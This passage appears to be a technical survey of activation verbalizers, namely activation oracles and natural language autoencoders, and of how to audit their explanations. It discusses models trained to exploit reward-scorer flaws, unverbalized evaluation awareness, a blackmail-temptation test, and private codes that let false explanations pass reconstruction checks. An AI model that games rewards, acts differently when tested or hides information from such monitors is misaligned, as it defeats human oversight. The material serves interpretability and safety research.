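The test used 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle received activations for 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the target's reasoning about both versions. For each phrase, it was asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems and never correctly identified the missing fact.

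This suggests that the oracle responds to the words and ignores the target's internal state. But the target may not have represented that anything was missing, in which case its activations contained no information about the omission. A probe that could tell the two versions apart would have shown that the information was there, but the study did not include a probe for this test.

In an arithmetic test, the oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target wrote it. It gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including those with correct answers of 138 and −8369. The researchers did not check the oracle's other candidates, and they caution that the correct number might have ranked high among them.

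They also asked the oracle why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed those that a language model could give from the preceding text, about 5% of all answers remained, roughly 100 out of 2,300. In another 15 cases, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the target changed course for a different reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword that appeared just before the recorded tokens.

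Qwen3 models have learned facts about topics that are politically sensitive in China but often deny or withhold them. The researchers asked the oracle about three such topics while the target gave censored replies. The oracle revealed withheld facts, but it revealed them more readily in the baseline where it received no activations. It had started as a copy of Qwen3, so it already contained these facts, and its fine-tuning seems to have weakened the effect of the training that suppresses them. Its answers were therefore not evidence of what the target was computing, even though they were true and about the right topic.

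Some results were positive. On 15 multiple-choice questions about why the target was changing course, the oracle scored 66%, compared with 47% for a language model that saw the same few tokens as text. The oracle also recovered the preceding words much better, with an F1 of about 45% against 19.5%. Both comparisons gave the oracle an advantage, because activations carry traces of earlier text that the language model did not see.

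Text inversion cannot explain the result of a third test. The researchers added a vector for the concept "pirate" to the target's activations, too weakly to change its output noticeably. A language model that read the output found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. Adding a vector directly probably creates a clearer signal than most natural thoughts would, so this is evidence that oracles can use activations, but not that they usually do.

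The way researchers score yes/no answers also affects the results. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. In their test of whether the target was flattering the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. When they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No" instead, the AUC (the probability that a case with flattery gets a higher "Yes" score than a case without it) was 0.83. The MATS study had already used AUC in its own version of the test and got only 0.60, from 20 prompts, so the preference for "No" does not explain all of that study's weak results.

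### Why two studies of verbalizers disagree

*Activation Oracles* and the paper by Li and colleagues both appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. One concludes that diverse training gives models a general ability to put activations into words, and the other warns of an illusion of interpretability. They differ in almost every part of the set-up:

| | Li and colleagues | *Activation Oracles* |
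|---|---|---|
| Target models | Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Training of the verbalizer | None, or LatentQA questions | LatentQA questions, classification and context prediction |
| Main tasks | Facts about things named in the input, invented people | Secrets and other results of fine-tuning, invented people |
| Accuracy on shuffled people | 3.5% (LatentQA-trained) | About 14% for open models, 35% for Claude |

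Both used invented people with shuffled attributes, so this is the closest comparison. The original dataset was not public, and *Activation Oracles* uses a reconstruction with 100 people. Often only three to five of them shared a given value, which implies 20 to 33 possible values and a chance level of roughly 3% to 5%. An untrained model scored about 5%, so the oracles' 14% reflects information from the target's weights, although about six out of seven of their answers were wrong.

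The measurements therefore conflict less than the conclusions. *Activation Oracles* tests whether a verbalizer can ever extract something that is absent from the input, and a score clearly above the baseline is enough to show this. Li and colleagues ask whether a reader can treat a description as evidence about the target, and 14% is far too low for that.

More varied training accounts for part of the remaining difference. In *Activation Oracles*, ten of twelve combinations of model and task did best with the full training mixture. Adding context prediction while keeping the number of examples at 400,000 also improved most measures. But Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 35% on the invented people with every training mixture, so the model, or the way it stores new facts, must matter too. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across the two studies.

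The kind of secret probably also matters. A model playing a guessing game can use its secret word in every reply, whereas a model fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people uses one person's favourite food only when asked about it. Even then, it may not use the fact reliably. The fine-tuned models in *Activation Oracles* answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions. If the target model cannot reliably use a fact, a verbalizer that misses it has not shown much of a weakness.

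*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* supports the idea that strongly imprinted secrets are easier to find. Its oracle named the exact secret word 94% of the time for targets fine-tuned only on the guessing game. For the targets behind the 21% figure, 90% of the training data was ordinary conversation. The models and prompts also differed, and the recorded text from the easier targets often contained hints, so dilution is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap.

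### What newer oracles have changed

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix the faults found in the MATS study. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that about half of the oracle's free-text answers in that study were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues mainly changed the training questions. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. They also trained on the target's own writing, and inserted activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.

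They evaluate the result with AObench, a set of tests covering areas that include secret words, arithmetic, flattery and missing information. One test inserts activations for identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. The overall score, adjusted so that chance is zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the better training questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The researchers report a significant improvement on the identical-tokens test, but they call the capability gains marginal overall and say the new oracles still hallucinate frequently.

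They also found that earlier tests had often given oracles too few activations. An oracle's explanations of why Qwen3-8B was about to change course averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it was given only the last token's activation. With activations from the last 50 tokens, they averaged 2.10, slightly better than Qwen3-8B's own explanations from the full text. Giving oracles more activations also reduced hallucinations, and discarding answers that changed between samples reduced them further.

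Training an oracle on the model it will examine can make it worse at reporting what that model's activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the share of secret words that an oracle named exactly fell from 94% to 71% after training on a target model with a different secret word, and to 35% after training on a target with the same one. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle encoded the word even when it failed to name it. The oracle may have learned to disregard the secret because it was present throughout training but never helped to answer a question.

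In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use text inversion as the verbalization method. Their system, AVPO, first reconstructs the target's input without access to the question, and a separate model then answers from the reconstruction alone. They trained the first stage to favor reconstructions that preserve the gist, details, names and numbers. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the target and the inverter, AVPO scored 61% on questions about short texts, compared with 42% for an Activation Oracle and 48% for a LatentQA verbalizer trained on the same data.

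The difference in invented details was larger. The researchers tested the systems on one-sentence summaries of patients, a kind of text that was not in the training data:

| Method | Invented a name | Correct name | Correct sex | Correct medical finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| LatentQA | 90% | 9% | 100% | 2% |
| AVPO | 10% | 3% | 70% | 12% |
| Model with no information | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

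When asked for a name, the two question-answering verbalizers almost always gave one, and it was almost always wrong. AVPO usually left the name out. But AVPO was no better than the signal-free baseline at giving the patient's sex, which the other two nearly always got right, so it had lost information that was clearly in the activation. Readers can at least compare AVPO's reconstruction with the real input to see which details it invented. However, training a system to reproduce the input doesn't reward it for reporting anything the target model added.

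The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) departs from the original recipe by taking activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) keeps the original recipe and uses it to examine whether a target model represents its situation as a test or as real use. It asks the question with the two answers in both orders, so that a preference for the option named last cancels out.

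Even with these changes, it is unclear whether oracles beat a text reader with equal training. Most text-only baselines use an ordinary model, while the oracle was trained on up to a million examples. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task as their oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they do not consider this strong evidence. If the result held across tasks, an oracle would add little for someone monitoring a model whose text they already have. It could still show whether a particular activation contains a particular piece of information, which the text cannot show.

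## Testing verbalizers trained to reconstruct activations

Question-answering verbalizers are hard to trust partly because a question can hint at its own answer. In a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, the verbalizer describes an activation in free text without being given a question. A second model, the reconstructor, then rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. Nobody has to know what the activation encodes, because the reconstruction is compared with the original activation. But a description can lead to an accurate reconstruction even if most of its claims are false.

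### The round trip

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them on activations from one middle-to-late layer. For the open models, each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the target on a text and record the activation at one token.
2. Insert the activation into a fixed prompt in place of one token's vector. The prompt asks for four or five snippets of text that describe the vector.
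3. Have the verbalizer write several explanations of the same activation.
4. Give each explanation to the reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one under study. A simple learned transformation turns its last vector into the rebuilt activation.
5. Measure the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and adjust the verbalizer to make the explanations with smaller errors more likely.

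The verbalizer can't copy the whole input, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer, but it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Because that baseline ignores the signal, a clearly positive FVE on new texts shows that the explanations depend on the activations. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. However, the score only compares reconstructed activations with the originals, so it doesn't test whether the claims in the explanations are true.

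### A first stage trained on Claude's guesses

Without preparation, a verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. In some early runs without preparation, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a first training stage. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer then learned to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

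Claude received the text but not the activation, so its answers were guesses about the target's processing. One text on Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". In its answer, Claude predicted that the account of a cabinet meeting would contain direct dialogue. The target may not have represented this prediction, but the verbalizer still learned that explanations contain such predictions. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

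Claude's guesses can give the verbalizer a language prior, and a penalty in later training keeps the verbalizer close to it. Some of the effect is harmless, such as the short paragraphs with bold headings that the verbalizer picks up from Claude and still writes at the end of training. More seriously, Claude had the whole text, while a single activation may hold only part of its content, so the verbalizer learns to write specific details even when the activation lacks them. Radiology report generators learned to write "unchanged" in the same way, from reports by radiologists who had seen an earlier scan.

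### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each explanation into claims and compared each claim with the input. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with only 28% of claims about named people, places or works and 24% of claims about finer details. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. A verbalizer could make this kind of error by getting the dynasty from the activation and the king from its prior.

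Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read explanations for repeated themes and put little weight on single details. This is sensible, but repetition may be weaker evidence than it seems. Themes are more often true than details and probably recur more often, which could explain part of the link between repetition and truth. A wrong guess can also recur if neighbouring activations share the theme that prompted it.

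The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. These differences were too noisy for identifying individual false claims. They suggest that further training should make explanations more truthful, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

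The rate of unsupported claims appears to be higher in smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. As reconstruction improved, the share of claims unsupported by the input rose, as did the number of writing faults. In the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported. The judge was given only the input text, so it may have counted some correct statements about the target model's plans as unsupported. This limitation can hardly explain the invented names, such as three different "real names" for one musician in a single explanation.

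Although the explanations contained more false claims, they also became more specific to their inputs. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model had to say who lent the book, using an explanation of either the right text or the other one. After the first stage, the right explanation typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the wrong explanation did. After a few hundred steps of reconstruction training, it made the correct answer three to eleven times as probable. The autoencoders therefore passed the same kind of control as giving a report generator another patient's X-ray.

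### Evidence that the explanations follow the target's state

Most of these checks concern the input text, which a reader can already see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their main tests, so those tests cannot reveal privileged information, meaning information available from the activations but not from the text. They also studied whether the target model represents its situation as a test, which the text does not settle.

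They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. Nobody can observe the target's belief directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it:

- **Tests against real use.** The explanations flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its own output.
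- **Steering.** The researchers computed a vector from the difference between prompts that announced a test and matching prompts that did not. Adding this vector to the target's activations raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **More realistic prompts.** Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like ordinary requests never raised the measure and often lowered it, though several of the differences were within the noise.

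All three results fit the prediction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an activation encoding "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is in benchmark format" would shift in the same way. So the results show that the explanations follow some difference between tests and real use, but not that the target believes it is being tested. Steering is the best evidence that the verbalizer reads the activation, but an added vector may be easier to detect than a natural thought. The measure also misses cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it found awareness of being tested less often than the model openly stated that awareness.

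Other findings were supported when the researchers checked them with separate methods. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the team to search for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies, which they found. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and this was supported by a separate method that traces which internal features contribute to an output.

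The team also edited explanations to change the target's behaviour. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the target's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. The edit didn't mention choosing odd numbers, so it didn't work just by making a particular answer more likely. A similar edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the planned rhyme of a poem about half the time.

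These are selected cases, so they don't show how many leads from explanations turn out to be wrong. The researchers also ran an auditing exercise on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been deliberately trained in an earlier study to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI auditors with the autoencoder could find this root cause without access to the training data. They could not do so reliably with earlier tools.

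However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the study. For the same reason, the Qwen3 oracle could reveal censored facts without receiving any activations. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system, which suggests that the activation did matter here. Running the verbalizer without activations would show how much of the information came from its weights alone. The source matters less to an auditor who only wants a lead to investigate.

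### Starting from false guesses

If training for reconstruction rewarded true explanations, it should correct a verbalizer that starts out writing false ones. Researchers in the MATS programme tested this in 2026 with Anthropic's published code and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one autoencoder on Claude's ordinary guesses. For another, they told Claude to identify the text's important features and then write related nonsense in which every statement was false.

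| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when rebuilding from Claude's guesses, after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Final FVE of the autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if Claude judged it true of the input text, with partial credit for partly true claims. One autoencoder wrote more than ten times as many plausible claims as the other, but they ended with almost the same FVE, so comparing them by FVE alone would have missed the difference. Reconstruction training also made the ordinary autoencoder less truthful, as in the study by Lek and colleagues.

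The same team found that reconstruction training can remove some of a verbalizer's habits. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reconstruction training, about an eighth of the total. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, 9% of the explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

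A remark that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it takes up space in an explanation limited to 150 tokens. Training therefore removes text that doesn't depend on the signal, the classic failure of captioners and brain decoders. It does little to remove false statements that vary with the activation, because these can still help the reconstructor.

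A few true words may also account for much of the score. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on Claude's final paragraph, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern the reconstructor could learn.

The experiment used one small model, a fifth of the usual number of documents, and guesses that no one would choose in practice, so it does not show that the explanations for Claude are this unreliable. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE (0.61) than either autoencoder in the experiment but made far more true claims, which is another sign that a higher FVE does not mean more true claims.

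### Flipping one claim at a time

A more direct audit changes a single claim and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did this for 1,517 specific claims in explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. The score was the similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, rescaled so that a reconstruction of an unrelated activation scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Unedited explanations averaged 0.84. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and about 4% lowered it by more than 0.02.

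The 2% is a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that matter. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, using the reconstruction score identified it only 28% of the time. If the flips missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%, although the control worked differently and the correction is rough.

The edits also need checking. One language model changed only the intended claim in 68% of its edits. In the rest, it often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made claims look about seven times as important as they were. Dingeto therefore used a model whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

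The activation may never have contained the missing details. Probes recovered specific facts from it only about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general subject. A failed probe doesn't prove that the details are absent, but here the result is consistent with the flips. If the activation lacks a name and the verbalizer writes one anyway, the name must come from the verbalizer's prior.

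An independent researcher got a different result by replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once. For an autoencoder trained on Qwen3.6-27B, this lowered the FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. About 90% of the specific claims were false, so false details were evidently helping the reconstructor. Both results can be correct, because if several names in an explanation suggest Korean history, the clue survives changing one of them but not changing them all. Some of the larger effect may also come from editing more words.

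### Identifying an activation without describing it

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes identification (telling which activation an explanation belongs to) from discrimination (telling a true explanation of an activation from a false one). A good reconstruction score can obscure the difference between these abilities. Training requires only identification, because it never compares rival explanations of the same activation.

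Denamganaï tested both with a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder's own reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the test selected the candidate whose activation was closer to the real one. For identification, Denamganaï compared the explanation of each of 40 conversations with each of eight explanations of other conversations. The test selected the correct explanation in all 320 comparisons.

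To test discrimination, another language model changed one claim in the explanation and almost nothing else. In an explanation of a conversation about trademark compliance, for example, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original now won only 60.2% of the comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Only 35 conversations had usable altered explanations, and the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have been unable to discriminate at all. Swapping a word without deliberately making a claim false gave results between 48% and 51%. Compared with those results, 60.2% hints at a weak preference for the unaltered claim.

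The angle between the reconstructed and real activations helps explain the result, because it grew more when the text was reworded than when a claim was made false. The angle was about 22 degrees before any edits. Changing a true claim to a false one added 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78.

The 60.2% is not a clean measure of sensitivity to truth, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder had no support in the input. If half of the altered claims had been false to begin with, even a perfect judge would have been scored correct in only about 75% of the comparisons. The reconstructor may therefore be somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones than the 60.2% suggests. Dingeto avoided this problem by measuring only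 whether flipping a claim affects the reconstruction, and also found that single claims rarely matter.

A verbalizer's explanations can identify activations well enough to reconstruct them and still all be false. Suppose a verbalizer writes "a text about cats" whenever the target reads about dogs, and "a text about dogs" whenever the target reads about cats. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer and learns to turn "cats" back into the activation for dogs, so every reconstruction is accurate. A mismatch control would correctly show that the verbalizer uses its signal, because exchanging the two activations would change the text. Only a comparison with the input would show that the verbalizer describes the signal wrongly.

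The same thing can happen within a sentence. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the activation, so the second part, which a safety researcher would care about most, could be missing or false without affecting the score.

Editing "reward" to "penalty" changed a statement about the target's situation, which changed the reconstruction and then the target's behaviour. This might seem to refute the argument. Šekrst and Geld reply that such words raise the score only by moving the vector to the right place. The evidence for the interpretation came from the experiment on the target, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also advise people to treat explanations as hypotheses to test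 by other means. The advice is hardest to follow for hidden goals and beliefs, which may have no independent test.

### Private codes

In the example of the cats and dogs, the verbalizer and reconstructor share a private code, in which words stand for something other than their ordinary meanings. Dingeto found such codes in a synthetic setting, where small models read stories made from a template. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The explanation placed Mia at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction scored 0.94, and changing "market" or "mirror" made it worse.

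Such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs. Dingeto confirmed them by giving the explanations to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their influence, so a weaker reconstructor does not explain the drop.

Tests on full-sized autoencoders point the other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations. The typical cost was 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation, although one rewrite in twenty cost more than 25%. Dingeto's own tests on the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder gave a similar result:

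| Change to the explanation | Share of the reconstruction score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 4% |

This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But rewording tests preserve the content of every claim, including the false ones. For example, a paraphrase or French translation of "Mia at the market" still mentions a market. These tests would therefore miss the kind of code that Dingeto found in the stories.

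The false names that helped to reconstruct Qwen3.6-27B's activations show that false content can carry information in larger models too. These names need not be a private code, because any reader would associate a Korean king with Korean history, even if the text never mentions that king. An independent reconstructor could distinguish the two, because it could use an ordinary association but not a private code. Dingeto's evidence from that test comes from the synthetic stories, where the models were tiny and the verbalizer had to fill every slot in the template, including slots whose content the target had not yet processed. Private codes are therefore a demonstrated risk of this kind of training, but nobody has shown that they are common in the released autoencoders.

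### Changing what training rewards

The researcher who worked with Qwen3.6-27B added a simple fact check to the reward: the share of names, numbers and similar details in the explanation that also appeared in the input. After 800 more training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42, so the false details were not needed for reconstruction. But the check counts only exact matches with the input. Like the text inversion of Zhao and colleagues, it does not reward correct claims about anything the target computed beyond what the input states.

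Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows it down to east or west. The usual reconstructor has to give a single answer, and east and west cancel out when averaged. Its expected error is therefore no smaller than it was without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

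The Flow-NLA method also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the reconstructor can now use the explanation to tell which direction is correct. The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same three models. Classification accuracy is how often a language model correctly answered questions about the input from the explanation alone.

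| Target model | Unsupported claims, ordinary | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, ordinary | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Flow-NLA reduced the number of unsupported claims with almost no loss of useful information, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward still depends on how well the text helps predict the activation, so a false statement that improves the prediction can raise the reward.

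Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the synthetic stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, 44% to 46% of the words that the verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with about 6% without the extra training. A probe on the same activations found those words with higher precision than the verbalizer, so the generated text still left out or distorted information that the activations contained. The method also works only for facts chosen in advance, and the extra training has to continue, because the benefit mostly disappeared within a few hundred steps after it stopped.

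## Auditing an activation verbalizer with methods from the three fields

Most people who use a verbalizer cannot retrain the target model to make its activations easier to read, so they have to judge the descriptions they get. They can borrow most of the checks they need from image captioning, radiology and brain decoding. The checks that take the least effort should come first, because there is no need to run the more demanding ones on a verbalizer that fails them.

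### Stating the claim and splitting the output

Someone who says that a verbalizer works may mean that its text depends on the activation, that the text is true of the input, that it adds to what the input already shows, or that it describes something the target model uses. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Similarly, in brain decoding, an EEG model can match a recording to a sentence without being able to write the sentence. The auditor should therefore write down the exact claim before running any test.

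In an invented audit based on a task from AObench, the set of oracle tests by Bauer and colleagues, a target model reasons about a multiple-choice exam question. Partway through, the auditor interrupts it and forces it to choose one of the four options. The verbalizer gets the question, the options and the activations from just before the interruption, and has to name the option the target will choose. The claim is that the verbalizer predicts this choice better than a reader of the target's written reasoning could. The auditor can test this because the forced answer shows what the target chose.

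The next step, splitting the output into claims, comes from captioning and radiology. Suppose the verbalizer writes, "The target is eliminating options, has ruled out B, leans towards C and is worried about a trick question." The auditor can check the first two claims against the written reasoning and the third against the forced answer. The auditor has nothing to check the worry against, so that claim should be counted separately as uncheckable. Vague statements also need their own count, because a statement like "The target is weighing its options" fits almost any reasoning, and a verbalizer could avoid errors by writing nothing else.

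### Removing and swapping the activation

Evaluators of image models withhold the picture, and the equivalent test for an activation verbalizer is to ask the same questions without inserting any activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports the MATS tests of the Qwen3 oracles and recommends making the run without activations a standard check. It also calls for tasks that a verbalizer cannot solve by recovering nearby text.

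The text-only baseline resembles the radiology tests in which a model answered from the case description without the scan. The baseline's score depends on how much text the language model gets. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the longer online account of the same tests, a language model had to explain why the target model was about to change course. It got none of 181 answers right from only the few tokens whose activations the oracle had received. When it also had the user's prompt, it got 51 right. A fair baseline needs all of the earlier text, because that text also shaped the activations.

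In the swap test, the auditor gives the verbalizer the original question but activations from a different question, much as evaluators in radiology substitute another patient's X-ray. As in brain decoding, the replacement should match the original in everything except the content under test. Here, that means the activations should come from a question in the same school subject and from the same stage of the reasoning. The auditor should repeat the swap many times, as in the permutation controls for brain decoders.

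### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose the audit covers 200 exam questions and gives these results:

| System | Input besides the question and options | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer | Right activations | 128 | 64% |
| Verbalizer | Activations from another question | 82 | 41% |
| Ordinary language model | Target's written reasoning | 116 | 58% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The verbalizer scores 41% with the wrong activations because it can often work out the correct answer from the question, and the target usually favours that answer too. The signal-free baseline is therefore 41%.

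The verbalizer scored 64% with the right activation and 41% with a wrong one, so its answers depend on the activation. The 23-point gap may overstate how much the right activation helps, because a wrong one can mislead the verbalizer. If the verbalizer scored 45% with no activation, the right activation would raise its score by 19 points and the wrong one would lower it by 4.

The gap that bears on privileged information is the 6 points between the verbalizer and the text reader. Both answered the same 200 questions, so the auditor can compare them question by question:

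| | Text reader right | Text reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer right | 98 | 30 |
| Verbalizer wrong | 18 | 54 |

The 152 questions on which both were right or both were wrong cannot separate them. That leaves 48, of which the verbalizer won 30 and lost 18. If the two were equally good, each would be expected to win about 24. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

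(30 − 18)² ÷ (30 + 18) = 144 ÷ 48 = 3.0

The result falls short of 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Two equally good systems would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 8% of the time, so the audit has shown neither that the verbalizer beats the text reader nor that the two are equal. If the true difference is 6 points and the systems disagree as often as they did here, an auditor would need about 520 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. The auditor should fix that number in advance, because adding questions until the result passes 3.84 makes a false positive more likely.

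Li and colleagues used the same test to compare verbalizers with their text-only baseline and raised the threshold because they ran it on several sets of questions. With six comparisons, the corrected threshold would be about 7.0.

Even a significant 6-point lead could come from the verbalizer's special training, so the auditor should also compare the verbalizer with a text reader trained on the same questions.

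### Rival claims and conflict cases

A free-text description doesn't come with a list of options to score, so the auditor has to supply alternatives to compare it with. The auditor can follow POPE, a captioning benchmark that includes questions about absent objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture. If a verbalizer writes that the target model is thinking about trademark law, "copyright law" is a better test than "cooking", because a verbalizer that detects only the general topic can still reject "cooking".

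Rival claims should also be about as common and as specific as the original. A language model tends to give common phrases a higher probability whatever the activation contains, and a vague claim is more likely to be true than a detailed one. Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), avoids the first problem by leaving a phrase's probability out of its score. It turns each candidate phrase into a vector by running the target model on a fixed prompt that contains the phrase, then compares that vector's direction with the activation's.

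The researchers tested the method on 2,400 puzzles that the target model could solve only through an unstated idea, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". When they put the right phrase on the candidate list, it ranked in the top ten for 80% to 99% of the puzzles, depending on the model. When the method had to propose its own candidates, the right phrase ranked in the top ten for only 23% to 62%. These scores are generous, because a top-ten place at any of several layers counted as a success. They still show that a good scoring rule cannot find a claim that is not among the candidates.

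Conflict cases come from visual question answering, where the test images include five-legged dogs and blue bananas. In the exam audit, the usual answer is the correct option, so the conflict cases are the questions on which the target favours a wrong one. If a verbalizer names the correct option on 30 of 50 such questions, it is probably solving the exam questions itself. If it names the target's wrong option on 30, it may be using the activation, but the written reasoning may also reveal the mistake, so the text reader has to answer the same 50 questions for comparison. The shuffled biographies in PersonaQA apply the same idea to facts stored in the target's weights.

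### Corroborating a claim with a probe or an intervention

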